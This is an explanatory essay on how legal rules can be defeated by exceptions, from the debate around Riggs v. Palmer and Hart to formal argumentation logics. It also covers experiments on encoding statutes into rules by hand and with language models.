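# Defeasibility of legal rules and formal models of legal reasoning for AI

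## What does it mean to say that a legal rule is defeasible, and who denies it?

Most legal rules attach a legal consequence to certain conditions. For instance, whoever culpably damages another person's property must pay for it. A rule is defeasible if its consequence follows from its conditions unless an exception or a stronger contrary reason applies. Someone who tears an attacker's coat in self-defence has damaged property but may owe nothing. Many legal philosophers hold that most or all legal rules are defeasible, and that nobody could list all the exceptions in advance. Since the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence and law have built formal logics on that view. Its critics reply that a fully stated rule would include its exceptions, or that the exceptions come from the habits of courts rather than from the rules themselves.

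The usual illustration is *Riggs v. Palmer*, which New York's highest court decided in 1889. Francis Palmer had made a will that left small sums to his two daughters and most of his estate to his grandson Elmer. In 1882 Elmer, then sixteen, poisoned his grandfather because he feared that he would change the will. The will was in due form, and the statutes on wills contained nothing about murderers. Judge Earl conceded in his opinion that those statutes, taken literally, gave Elmer the property, but the court refused to let him have it.

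Earl had two grounds. The first was the lawmakers' intention. Since they could not write down every case, a judge should imagine asking them whether they meant to cover this one, and give the answer that an upright and reasonable lawmaker would have given. On this ground, the statute did not cover Elmer's case. The second was a set of common-law maxims that, in Earl's view, control the operation of all laws. One of them is that no one may acquire property by his own crime. On this ground, the statute did cover the case, but the maxims overrode it.

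Judge Gray dissented because the statute named the ways a person could revoke or alter a will and ruled out any other. He agreed that disinheriting murderers would be reasonable, but took this as a reason for the legislature to pass a law, which it had not done.

Listed exceptions to a legal rule are those stated in the legal text or in settled case law. The ways of revoking a will that the statute named are listed exceptions to the rule that a valid will takes effect. Elmer's crime was an unlisted exception, which the literature calls implicit, because no text stated it and a court recognised it anyway. An unlisted exception can later become a listed one. Most American courts at first rejected the decision as judicial overreach, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Riggs v. Palmer*, but it is now a bedrock principle of New York law. Its scope has continued to change.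 The New York Appellate Digest's *Husband, Criminally Responsible for the Death of His Mother-in-Law, Could Not Inherit* (2014) summarises a ruling against a man who would have received his victim's estate indirectly, through his wife's estate.

### Hart's "unless"

The idea of defeasibility is older than the word. Earl cited Aristotle on correcting laws that fail because they are general, and Leibniz held that every law applies only until someone proves an impediment. In his 1949 paper "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights", the Oxford philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the term "defeasible" from property law, where it describes an interest that continues unless a certain event ends it.

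Hart gave the example of a student of contract law who has learned the positive conditions of a valid contract, such as two parties, an offer and an acceptance. In a passage that the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor quotes in a chapter on defeasibility in law, Hart says the student has still to learn what can follow the word "unless", which includes fraud, duress and a number of other defences. Hart thought it misleading to replace this list with one more positive condition, such as that both parties consented freely, because the defences have no single ingredient in common. "Free consent" is only a short way of referring to them, so someone who wants to know what it requires has to go back to the list.

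Hart's paper also claimed that a sentence such as "he did it" primarily ascribes responsibility for an action, much as a verdict does, rather than describing the action. This claim drew most of the criticism. The philosopher Peter Geach attacked it in 1960, and *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida, 2016) presents his charge as being that Hart failed to distinguish calling a thing "P" from predicating "P" of it. Someone who says that Smith will be in trouble if he hit her does not accuse Smith, yet "he hit her" means the same there as it does in an accusation, so its meaning cannot lie in the act of accusing. Hart disowned the paper in 1968. Some people have since treated this as a reason to drop defeasibility too, which is a mistake if *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* (Loui, 1995) is right that the critics found defeasibility the most agreeable part of the paper.

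Hart kept the central idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he wrote that a rule ending with the word "unless" is still a rule. He gives the moral example of a man who promises to visit a friend and then finds that keeping the promise would mean neglecting someone dangerously ill. The man may break his promise, but the rule that promises are binding still holds.

Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, sees a dilemma in the "unless" clause. If it introduces a complete list, the exceptions can be stated in full, which Hart denied. If it means only "unless there is reason not to", the rule is trivial. Holton avoids the dilemma by letting the clause refer to other rules without naming them. A rule applies to a case if no further fact and further rule supersede it. A superseding rule contains all the conditions of the first, adds at least one more, and has an incompatible conclusion.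 For example, "Whoever dishonestly takes another's property, meaning to keep it, is guilty of theft" is superseded by a rule that adds duress as a condition and concludes "not guilty". The clause has content because it is sometimes false. People can use it without knowing every exception, but they can't be quite certain that it holds.

Since Hart, writers have applied the word "defeasible" to inferences, the legal process and theories of the law. An inference is defeasible when a new premise can remove a conclusion that was justified before. Logicians call such reasoning nonmonotonic, in contrast to deduction, where adding premises never removes a conclusion. The legal process is defeasible because its outcome depends on what the parties have argued and proved so far, and a later step can reverse it. Theories of the law are defeasible because a better account of the same statutes and precedents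 may replace the one that lawyers now accept.

There is some experimental evidence for the first of these. Sartor reports a 2016 study by Gazzo Castañeda and Knauff, who told participants that anyone who kills a person should be punished for manslaughter and that Bert had killed a person. Most concluded that Bert should be punished, but withdrew that conclusion on learning that a psychological disorder had left him unable to control his actions. Lawyers were better than laypeople at withdrawing conclusions when the law recognised the exception. This result concerns listed exceptions, so it does not show whether people (or courts) would do the same with an exception that nobody had stated. It also leaves open whether the law *should* be set out in this form.

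### Restating the rules in full

The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin thought that it should not. In *Normative Systems* (1971) they proposed that legislators and scholars restate the law, or at least parts of it, as a set of axioms, as Euclid did for geometry. If a rule reads "if A then C" and B is an exception, the restated rule is "if A and not B then C". Once negative conditions like this have replaced Hart's "unless" for every exception, no two rules conflict, and the parties' rights and duties can be deduced from the axioms and a description of the case.

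This handles listed exceptions. For unlisted ones, Alchourrón later offered a dispositional account, on which a circumstance is an implicit exception if the lawmaker would have accepted it as one had they considered it when making the rule. The interpreter must then find these exceptions and add them to the rule. This account is close to Earl's first ground in *Riggs* and has the same weakness. Earl's imagined lawmaker is "upright and reasonable", so a judge who answers for him relies partly on the judge's own sense of what is reasonable. If the question is instead what New York's actual legislators would have said, it is a historical question, and there may be no evidence to answer it.

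In a passage that Sartor quotes, the American legal theorist Frederick Schauer concludes that defeasibility is "not a property of rules at all" but a feature of how a decision-making system treats them. He accepts that rules pick out cases by general features, so some of the cases they cover will fall outside their purpose. A legal system may let judges adapt a rule on the spot to avoid a bad result, or it may require them to apply the rule as written and accept the bad result for the sake of predictability. The same wording could therefore be a defeasible rule in one country and a strict one in another.

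In *Why Is Legal Reasoning Defeasible?* (2002), the Spanish legal philosopher Juan Carlos Bayón argues against defeasibility by taking the arguments for it one at a time. The first concerns the burden of proof, the duty of one party to establish a point or lose on it. A claimant who proves offer and acceptance wins unless the defendant proves fraud, so the court seems to reach its conclusion without having established that there was no fraud. Bayón answers that one norm determines when a contract is valid, while another directs the judge to declare it valid if the claimant has proved the positive conditions and the defendant has not proved an exception. The judgment follows by ordinary deduction from the second norm and the trial record. Bayón takes this point from Jorge Rodríguez and Sucar. Rodríguez is among those who consider the very notion of a defeasible legal norm muddled.

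Outside the courtroom, people reason with incomplete knowledge. A lawyer who has seen a signed contract concludes that it is valid, then changes her mind when she learns of fraud. Defenders of defeasibility say that she kept all her premises and added one. Bayón says that she gave up a premise, the assumption that nothing was out of order. On his reading, her reasoning was deductive throughout but had a false premise, so the example shows only that lawyers are fallible. Defenders object that this begs the question, because it adds a hidden premise to make the reasoning deductive. Bayón replies that they have not yet explained what is wrong with adding it.

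Statutes also often put a rule in one place and its exceptions in another. A faithful formal version would keep them separate and use the logic to resolve conflicts between them, so that an exception can be added without rewriting the rule. But according to Bayón, how to divide the law into individual rules depends on what one wants to do with them. A complete formal version must also state which rules take precedence over which, and this removes much of the promised convenience.

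The remaining claim is that legal rules are open-ended, because any of them may conflict with a legal principle in ways nobody can specify beforehand. Bayón grants that a legal system may contain such rules. Whether it does depends on its interpretive practice, since courts may treat some rules as closed to exceptions based on principles, and may already have a settled ranking of the principles that conflict. If *all* rules were open-ended and no such ranking existed, judges would have reasons to weigh but no way to weigh them, and the law would settle hardly any case. A defender might reply that a good judge sees the right answer in each case without any general standard. Bayón doubts that such a decision would differ from an arbitrary one, because a fact that is a good reason in one case must also be a good reason in similar cases.

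I take that to be effective against the universal thesis... 

This argument does not refute the weaker thesis that many rules have some unlisted exceptions. *Riggs* is an example. The maxim Earl relied on is general, and later courts could apply it to other killers.

Another objection distinguishes a legal text from the norm that a reader draws from it. The text is only a string of words and can neither hold nor fail to hold. The norm is the product of interpretation, and to say that a court "defeated" it is to say that the court did not read the text in the most obvious way. For the Italian theorist Riccardo Guastini, defeasibility is a new name for a familiar technique, restrictive interpretation. A good test case in Earl's opinion is a barber who opened a vein in the streets of Bologna, where a statute punished whoever drew blood there. In the stock example from logic, a penguin refutes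 the belief that all birds fly, but the barber's case refutes nothing, and a judge could still convict him. To acquit, the judge has to decide that the statute does not cover barbers and give reasons. Reasons of the same sort, such as the purpose of the statute or a constitutional principle, can also justify extending a rule. This account fits Earl's first ground well but his second less well, because there he set a maxim above the statute instead of reinterpreting it.

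### Rules and the reasons behind them

The Dutch legal theorist Jaap Hage argues that a rule can bind people even if it is open to unlisted exceptions, because the rule replaces the reasons its maker weighed. On his account, those reasons no longer count separately when the rule applies, and only a reason the maker did not weigh can defeat it.

Suppose that a town council bans vehicles from a park after weighing quiet and the safety of walkers against the convenience of drivers. A driver who would save ten minutes by cutting through has a reason to do so, but the rule excludes that reason because the council has already counted it. Now suppose that the driver's passenger is having a heart attack and the shortest way to the hospital is through the park. If the council never considered emergencies, the rule does not exclude the need to save a life. Someone has to weigh that need against the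 rule, including whatever reasons there are for following rules in general, and the need would presumably win. But if the council had considered emergencies and decided that even then drivers must go around, the rule would exclude that need too, and the driver would have to find another reason to drive through.

So a rule can settle most cases without weighing and still have exceptions that nobody has listed. But one must then know what the rule-maker weighed, which Bayón remarks is harder than it looks. *Riggs* illustrates the difficulty. Earl argued that New York's lawmakers knew of the European codes that barred murderers from inheriting, and left out such a provision because they thought the common-law maxims sufficient. Gray inferred from the same omission that the legislature had taken entire control of the subject and had made no such exception.

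Sartor's reply to the axiomatic ideal is more practical. Even if scholars could find all the exceptions, he doubts that a full restatement would make the law easier to understand or apply, because every rule would have to list all its exceptions. The restatement would also have to change whenever an exception changed. And it would give no provisional answers, since under "if A and not B then C" nobody may conclude C before establishing that B is absent. A defeasible rule lets one conclude C from A alone and withdraw that conclusion if B is later established.

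Sartor adds that stating the law as a flat list of conditions loses information. European data protection law generally requires a person's consent before anyone processes their data, but it allows processing without consent in some situations and demands more than consent in others. Each departure protects a competing right or interest, and lawyers use that purpose to work out how far the departure extends. A flat list would preserve the results but omit these purposes, so anyone reconsidering a choice would have to return to the original materials. Sartor accepts that axioms may be better for exhaustively analysing a small set of norms.

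### Logic and the powers of judges

The parties to this dispute disagree less than they seem to, because they are answering two different questions. One is about logical form. Sartor calls a norm defeasible if someone can accept the norm, accept that its conditions are met, and still reject its conclusion. An exception to such a norm can therefore be added without changing the norm itself, and it doesn't matter who has the authority to add it. All the rules could be defeasible in a country where only the legislature can create exceptions, while judges could be free to rewrite the rules often in a country where every rule is strict.

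The two camps disagree less about logic than their language suggests. Sartor accepts that, if all the facts of a case are known, one can convert a body of defeasible rules into axioms that give the same results. Hage (2003), in *Law and Defeasibility*, defends nonmonotonic logic as the natural way to model the defeat of a legal justification, but says it is not necessary. With Holton's "unless" clause, too, the conclusion follows by ordinary deduction once someone adds the premise that nothing supersedes the rule. The camps still disagree about which form is easier to write, maintain and reason with before all the facts are known. Alchourrón's rewriting, Bayón's hidden premises and Sartor's complaint about unwieldy rules all concern this practical question.

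Schauer's thesis and the dispute between Earl and Gray concern the other question, which is what judges may do. Earl and Gray could both have accepted any of these logics, but they disagreed about whether a court had the power to add an exception that the statute did not contain. Hage's account also bears on this question, since it specifies which reasons a judge may still weigh.

Holton shows that the question of power is awkward for anyone who follows Hart. If every rule ends in "unless", and judges may recognise new exceptions, something has to stop them from finding one whenever they dislike a result. A further rule could limit when they may do so, but if that rule also ends in "unless", it needs another rule to limit its own exceptions, and so on. A legal system can stop this regress by treating some rules as strict, which Schauer and Bayón both say it may do. Gray treated the statute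 on wills as strict, and on his reading Elmer Palmer would have kept the farm.

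## How does a formal model decide between a rule and its exceptions?

A computer that applies legal rules needs a way to withdraw a conclusion when new information shows that an exception applies, and deduction doesn't provide one. In a deductively valid inference, the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which all the premises are true. Adding a premise can only rule out some of those situations, so the conclusion is still true in any that remain.

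Suppose a program for contract law, Hart's subject, contains the rules "if there is an offer and an acceptance, there is a contract" and "if the person accepting was insane, there is no contract". Given an offer, an acceptance and proof of insanity, the program deduces both that there is a contract and that there is none. Worse, in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Adding "and the person accepting was not insane" to the conditions of the first rule, as the axiomatic ideal requires, removes the contradiction but also prevents the program from giving provisional answers.

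In nonmonotonic reasoning, adding premises can remove the support for a conclusion. A conclusion C may follow from a set of premises S but not from S together with further premises T, even though everyone still accepts every premise in S.

### Two ways to write an exception

Prakken and Sartor (2015), in *Law and Logic*, encode the insanity exception in two ways. One adds a condition to the general rule (the arrow means "then presumably"):

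- r1: offer and acceptance and no provable exception to r1 ⇒ contract
- r2: insane ⇒ exception to r1

To check the last condition of r1, the program searches for a proof that there is an exception. If the search fails, the condition counts as met, which logicians call negation as failure. If the only facts are an offer and an acceptance, the search fails and the program concludes that there is a contract. Adding the fact of insanity allows the program to prove an exception using r2, so r1 no longer yields its conclusion. To conclude that there is *no* contract, the program needs a further rule, "insane ⇒ no contract", which Prakken and Sartor include.

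Negation as failure suits exceptional circumstances because a court may disregard them until someone proves them. It is wrong for negative facts that a party must prove. If a benefit is open only to unmarried people, an office should not treat an applicant as unmarried just because its files contain no marriage certificate.

The other encoding leaves the general rule alone and ranks it below the exception:

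- r1: offer and acceptance ⇒ contract
- r2: insane ⇒ no contract
- r2 has priority over r1

When both rules apply, the one with priority prevails.

Priorities between rules can come from old legal maxims, which prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor report in *Argumentation in legal reasoning* that researchers who built these maxims into their logics soon realised that they settle only a minority of conflicts. Whether one rule is more specific than another may depend on what the legislature wanted to achieve. The maxims also usually cover enacted rules, not the rules that lawyers extract from past cases. And they can favour opposite rules, for instance when a recent state law conflicts with an older federal one. Prakken and Sartor therefore published a logic in 1996 in which a priority is a conclusion that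 people can argue for and against like any other.

### Arguments that defeat one another

In these models, an argument is a chain of steps from facts and rules to a conclusion. One argument rebuts another by supporting the opposite of its conclusion or of an intermediate step, and undercuts it by showing that its rule does not apply in this case. Two arguments with contradictory conclusions rebut each other, and only a priority can determine which prevails. Undercutting is one-way because, as Sartor points out, the undercut argument contains nothing against its attacker. An attack that succeeds after any priorities are taken into account is called a defeat.

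In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed how to choose among arguments without examining their content or internal structure. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation that specifies which arguments defeat which. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for each argument that defeats it, some member of S defeats that defeater. An argument without defeaters is therefore acceptable with respect to any set, including the empty set.

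A simple procedure starts with the empty set and adds every argument without defeaters, since only these are acceptable with respect to the empty set. It then adds every argument that is acceptable with respect to the enlarged set, and repeats this step until nothing changes. For a finite number of arguments, the result is the *grounded extension*, the smallest set that has no defeats among its members and contains exactly the arguments acceptable with respect to it.

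Sartor, in *Argumentation in AI and law*, illustrates the approach with a rule that anyone who drives faster than 50 km/h owes a fine of 100 euros. The rule is defeasible, because the driver might be taking a badly injured person to hospital. Suppose that the police stop a driver called Lisa and that three arguments come up:

- A: Lisa drove at 80 km/h where the limit is 50, so she owes 100 euros.
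- B: Lisa testifies that she was carrying a seriously injured passenger, so the speeding rule does not apply.
- C: The hospital's records show no serious injury, so the passenger was not seriously injured.

B undercuts A. C rebuts an intermediate step of B, the claim that the passenger was seriously injured. We assume for now that the court ranks hospital records above a driver's own word, so C defeats B and B does not defeat C.

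With A alone, nothing defeats A, so the accepted set is {A} and Lisa pays the fine. With A and B, the procedure accepts B in the first round because B has no defeater. It never accepts A, because B defeats A and nothing defeats B. The accepted set is {B}, and no accepted argument supports the fine. With all three, the procedure accepts only C in the first round. In the second round it adds A, because C defeats B, A's only defeater. The accepted set is {A, C}, and Lisa pays the fine.

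The return of A is called reinstatement. Argument C defeats the argument against fining Lisa but adds no new reason to fine her. As information was added, the answer changed from yes to no and back to yes, without any change to the speeding rule.

In Sartor's own continuation, Lisa relies on a separate rule about necessity, under which she owes nothing. Her argument and the argument for the fine rebut each other, and neither prevails until someone adds that exceptions take priority over the rules they qualify. Sartor treats this priority argument as an attack on the attack against Lisa's defence. With that attack cancelled, her defence defeats the argument for the fine. If it then turns out that the "necessity" was a business meeting, an argument that such meetings do not count as necessity undercuts her defence and reinstates the argument for the fine.

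The grounded extension is cautious, sometimes too cautious. Suppose that the police used two speed meters that morning, one of which reads 10 km/h too low, and nobody knows which one measured Lisa's speed. One argument concludes that she drove at 80 and another that she drove at 90. They defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains neither of them, nor any argument for a fine that builds on them, even though she was speeding either way. Sartor instead considers every consistent way of marking the arguments as accepted or rejected. A conclusion is justified if each marking includes an accepted argument for it, even if the argument is not always the same. Lisa's fine is justified under this test.

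### The law as a dispute

These models treat the law as material that the parties to a dispute can argue from. Prakken and Sartor's reasons are that legislators cannot foresee every case, so they write in general terms such as "duty of care", and that the parties have opposite interests in how a court reads those terms. Conflicting arguments are still usable because the procedure selects among them, whereas a contradiction makes a set of axioms useless, as the contract example showed.

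Prakken and Sartor consider unlisted exceptions to statutes rare in practice, partly because general clauses such as self-defence and force majeure already cover many unforeseen cases. Disputes about what a rule's conditions mean are much more frequent. Sartor also grants that purely deductive systems have worked well in areas such as taxation and social security, which have many uncontroversial rules.

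A dispute can also end in a tie. Suppose the hospital's records turn out to be incomplete and the court finds them exactly as credible as Lisa. Then B and C defeat each other. Every argument now has a defeater, so the procedure accepts nothing in the first round, and the grounded extension is empty. The court must still decide whether Lisa pays, and the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof.

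If Lisa must prove her exception, Prakken and Sartor let an argument for the exception defeat its opponent only if that argument is stronger. When B and C are equally strong, C still defeats B but B no longer defeats C, so the accepted set is {A, C} and Lisa pays. If the authorities must disprove the exception, B and C continue to defeat each other and the set stays empty. The authorities need an accepted argument for the fine and have none, so on the same evidence Lisa pays nothing.

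The burden of proving an exception differs from one kind of case to another. Under Dutch and Italian law, a person who claims to have been insane when accepting an offer loses on that point if the evidence is balanced. In criminal cases, the accused usually has to produce only some evidence of self-defence, after which the prosecution must disprove it to a higher standard of proof than in civil cases. Prakken and Sartor represent this higher standard as a margin by which the argument against self-defence must be stronger. Otherwise, the two arguments defeat each other and the court acquits.

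Those who prefer to model evidence with probabilities object that defeat should then be a matter of degree. Prakken and Sartor reply that a court's final decision is also all or nothing. This is a fair defence of the last step, but someone still has to measure the strength of the arguments, and Prakken and Sartor leave open how those strengths relate to probabilities.

So far all the arguments have been available from the start. In a real case the parties present them in turn, and what one side concedes or fails to answer affects the result. Researchers model this with dialogue protocols, which specify who may make which move and when. An early example is *The Pleadings Game* (Gordon 1993), a formal two-player game for the stage of a civil case at which the parties find out what they disagree about.

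The players are a plaintiff and a defendant, who may concede or deny a statement, defend a claim with an argument or counterargument, or declare a new rule. They may not contradict themselves or answer the same statement twice. On each turn, a player must answer all the opponent's unanswered statements that bear on a point still in dispute. The game ends when no such statements remain. If nothing is then in dispute, the plaintiff wins if the main claim follows from what the players have put on record, and otherwise the defendant wins. If something is still in dispute, the game is a draw and the case goes to trial.

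In Gordon's example, Smith and Jones both lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, and Miller has repaid neither. Which lender gets paid first depends partly on whether Smith took the legal steps needed to secure his claim on the ship. Smith argues that taking possession of the ship was enough under the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law. Jones replies that the Ship Mortgage Act (in a version Gordon made up) requires the lender to file a statement. Smith answers that the Code is newer, and Jones replies that the Act is federal and therefore higher. Smith concedes this, since he had already stated that newer laws prevail except over higher ones. The game ends in a draw, with questions left for trial, including whether Smith has the ship and whether he filed the statement. The players settled which maxim prevails by arguing about it inside the game, as the 1996 logic also allows.

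### How courts add exceptions

The exceptions in the examples so far were supplied in advance, but courts also make exceptions themselves, and a line of research models how far earlier decisions limit courts in doing so. It describes cases by *factors*, typical features that favour one side. In a dispute over trade secrets, a signed non-disclosure agreement favours the plaintiff, while the fact that anyone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart favours the defendant.

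Prakken and Sartor turn each precedent into two conflicting rules and a priority. One rule derives the decision from P, all the factors for the winner, and the other derives the opposite from Q, all the factors for the loser. The priority, P > Q, records that the court found P weightier. It still holds if someone adds factors to P or removes factors from Q, since either change only strengthens the winner's side. If a factor is missing from P, however, the precedent no longer establishes the priority, because that factor may have been decisive.

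The philosopher John Horty built on this to define when a later court may depart from a precedent. A decision is permissible if the priority it creates is consistent with the priorities that earlier decisions imply. If the precedents imply Y > X, for example, a court may not hold that X > Y, because that would overrule a precedent, which common-law judges may do only in special conditions. Often a court may either follow a precedent or *distinguish* it by pointing to a factor that makes the new case different. Even following a precedent can change the law, because the new decision adds a priority of its own that limits what later courts may decide.

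Prakken and Sartor illustrate the choice with an American employment case. In *Monge v. Beebe Rubber Co* (Lampron, 1974), Olga Monge, a machine operator in a New Hampshire rubber factory, claimed that her foreman had harassed her because she refused to go out with him, and that his hostility eventually led to her dismissal. She was employed "at will", meaning for no fixed period, and under several precedents an employer could dismiss such a worker for any reason or none. The jury concluded that she was dismissed out of malice. Judge Lampron kept the old rule but added an exception, holding that an employer who dismisses someone out of bad faith, malice or retaliation breaches the contract.

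Horty's test depends on the factors in the earlier cases, not on how broadly the judges phrased their rule, so it doesn't matter that "any reason or none" literally covers malice. If no earlier court had upheld a malicious dismissal, no precedent ranked employment at will above malice, and the New Hampshire court could decide either way. If an earlier court had upheld one, a decision for Monge would have overruled that precedent. If the New Hampshire court had sided with the rubber company, the next worker in Monge's position would have needed a court willing to overrule *Monge*.

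Malice went from an unlisted exception to a listed one in 1974, but its limits were still open to argument. The federal district court in New Hampshire recounts that in 1980 the state's highest court limited the exception to workers dismissed for doing something that public policy would encourage, or for refusing to do something it would condemn. Workers must now prove this as well as the employer's bad faith, malice or retaliation. According to *Cloutier v. Great Atlantic*, decided seven years after *Monge*, the at-will rule still holds outside the exceptions that legislatures and courts have made.

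### What people have to supply

Horty's test shows that the New Hampshire court was free to create the exception, but not that it should have done so. The court reasoned from the employer's interest in running the business, the worker's interest in keeping the job, and the public's interest in a proper balance between the two. Prakken and Sartor reconstruct the decision as a preference for secure employment and the public good over freedom of enterprise. A program can take the judges' preference as a premise and derive the priority from it.

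Old hunting cases raise the same difficulty. In *Pierson v. Post*, a man chasing a fox lost his claim to it because he had not caught it before someone else stepped in and killed it. In *Keeble v. Hickeringill*, a man who made his living from the wild ducks on his pond won against a neighbour who scared them away, although he had not caught them either. Bench-Capon and colleagues imagine a new plaintiff who hunts for a living and has caught nothing. He argues for following *Keeble* because it encourages economic activity, and his opponent argues for following *Pierson* because it protects legal certainty. The logic can represent both arguments, but someone has to rank the two values. A ranking that is right for one case may be wrong for the next, because decisions can serve a value to different degrees. Prakken and Sartor suggest that this is why legal practice recognises almost no general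 hierarchy of values.

People must also supply the facts and the exceptions. If nobody mentions the passenger, the model accepts A and Lisa pays, because nothing in the procedure prompts anyone to look for missing facts. Likewise, a program that contained New York's statutes on wills as they stood in 1889, with a "no provable exception" condition on every rule, would have given Elmer Palmer the farm because nobody had written down an exception for it to find. To reach the court's result, someone would first have had to add the maxim against profiting from one's own crime and rank it above the statutes.

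Sartor accepts this as part of using a formal logic. The logic tests whether the conclusions follow from the premises, and people have to judge the premises. He also thinks this reliance on people is the main reason these models have had little effect on legal practice so far. Translating the law into formal rules is expensive, and the results are often idiosyncratic or doubtful. He suggests that large language models might do part of this work by extracting rules and arguments from legal texts.

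## How reliably can law with listed exceptions be encoded and applied by machines?

An encoding translates a legal text into formal rules that a computer can run. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) encodes a large part of the British Nationality Act 1981 in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of if-then rules. Under the Act's first subsection, a child born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if the mother or father is a citizen or has settled there. The program prompts the user for the facts it needs and can explain its answers.

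The next subsection has a listed exception: it treats an abandoned newborn as born in the country to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". The programmers wrote this with negation as failure, so the child counts as a citizen unless the program can prove that the birth took place elsewhere or that neither parent qualified.

Later sections of the Act often forced the programmers to change rules they had already written. For instance, only a legitimate child had a "father" under the Act, but a child could become legitimate if the parents later married. The programmers therefore had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on a certain date" in every rule that used it.

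The Act that Sergot and colleagues chose was well suited to encoding because it was fairly self-contained and had no case law when they began in 1983. They left vague terms to the user, so the program would give conditional answers, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. They stressed that they had tried only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning in general.

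This limited aim suits routine work such as taxation and social security. Prakken and Sartor report that rule-based systems greatly reduced the errors that benefits clerks made because they did not know all the regulations or could not handle their complicated conditions. But a program applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically raised debts against people it flagged as having been overpaid welfare. Because the system contained legal errors, the government made hundreds of thousands of false claims, and it later settled a class action for more than A$1.8 billion.

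### Rules about what people must and may do

Citizenship is a status, but many laws impose duties. Defeasible Deontic Logic combines defeasible rules and priorities with marks for duties and permissions, which is what "deontic" refers to. A rule has the form

r: a₁, …, aₙ ⇒ c

where r is the rule's name, a₁ to aₙ are its conditions and c is its conclusion. The mark [O] before a conclusion means that something is obligatory, [F] that it is forbidden and [P] that it is permitted. A separate list states which rules have priority over which.

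One clause of Australia's Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code says that a phone company may close a complaint only with the consumer's consent, or if it has complied with any of three other clauses. Leaving those three aside for the moment, the encoding is:

- r1: complaint ⇒ [F] close the complaint
- r2: complaint, consumer consents ⇒ [P] close the complaint
- r2 has priority over r1

To prove a conclusion, the program first looks for a supporting rule whose conditions all hold. Then, for each rule that supports the opposite conclusion, it must either show that one of the rule's conditions fails or defeat the rule with a stronger one whose conditions all hold.

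Suppose a consumer has complained and has not agreed to close the complaint. Rule r1 applies, and the program discards r2, the only opposing rule, because the consumer has not consented. The company is therefore forbidden to close the complaint. If the consumer consents, both rules apply and r2 defeats r1, so the company may close it. Without the priority of r2 over r1, the program could prove neither the prohibition nor the permission. Each of the three other clauses needs its own rule like r2, with priority over r1.

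### Three coders and one statute

Experienced people translate the same law into code differently. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding legislation*, tested this in late 2020 with three legally trained research assistants who had worked together on a project to encode Australian legislation. In the first week, each worked alone to encode four sections of the Copyright Act that allow fair dealing with a work, for example for research or parody. In the second week, they met for two hours to agree on the basic terms, then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and how people infringe it.

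In the first week, each coder wrote about sixty or seventy rules, but no two coders wrote an identical rule. In the second week, agreement on rules averaged 1%. The researchers then tidied the files by hand, for instance by putting all the terms into the present tense and repairing rules that would not run. This raised agreement to 17% for the first week and 39% for the second.

Some of the remaining differences were matters of style. One section gives the owners of copyright in certain works, "other than a computer program", the exclusive right to rent them out commercially in a sound recording. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the rule. Another wrote a general rule, a separate rule for computer programs and a priority between them. These encodings reflect the two sides of the old dispute between Alchourrón and the defenders of defeasibility. Here they give the same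 answer about computer programs, but comparing the text of the rules still counts them as a disagreement.

A follow-up experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025), gave two groups of four law students in Dhaka a fixed method for picking out terms, duties and conditions. The researchers supervised them on some sections but not others.

| Who encoded | Identical rules | After matching up differences in wording |
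|---|---|---|
| Three experienced coders, alone | 0% | 17% |
| The same coders, after agreeing on terms | 1% | 39% |
| Two groups of students, alone | 18% | 38% |
| The same groups, under supervision | 87% | 97% |

The supervised result shows that people can learn to encode law uniformly, but not that their shared reading is correct, since it may just be their supervisors' reading. Both experiments were also very small, and both used the fair dealing exceptions for the unaided work and the sections on the nature of copyright for the aided work, so some of the improvement may be due to easier text.

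Coders could agree perfectly on an encoding and still be wrong about the law. In Australia only the courts can settle what a statute means, so Witt and colleagues could not say how closely any of their coders' rules matched the statute's meaning. A coder who decides that two phrases mean the same thing, or that a condition belongs to one rule rather than another, has interpreted the statute, and a court may later interpret it differently.

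### Encoding with language models

An experienced coder reportedly encodes only four or five pages of law a day, and many coders burn out. So Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models do the encoding. They tested eight models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, on the complaint-handling rules of the telecommunications code. They gave each model step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

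The researchers scored the output with six questions, asked in order: whether the rules covered the whole passage, and then whether each rule was well formed, was faithful to the text, had the right deontic mark, had the right conditions and used sensible names. A rule that failed one question got no credit for the later ones, and an incomplete set of rules lost half its score. An early version of the instructions produced a faulty rule *obliging* a company to close a complaint once the consumer consents.

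They also compared the output with 52 rules that experts had written earlier for the same passages. The best setups each reproduced 36 (69%) with equivalent conditions and conclusions. One of these, using o3, got the conclusion right for 44 rules but the conditions wrong for eight of those.

The figure understates how well the models did in one respect, because the comparison also penalised rules that the text supports but the experts had left out. For example, some models encoded a passage of the code that gives certain rights to consumers who ask for urgent treatment, which the experts had not encoded. In other respects the figure overstates how well they did. The researchers left out priorities between rules, which they said were rare in this text, so the test did not cover this way of settling conflicts between a rule and its exceptions. The models also failed to follow cross-references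 through. They produced conditions such as "has complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but no rule elsewhere established when a company had complied with that clause, so the encoded exception could never apply.

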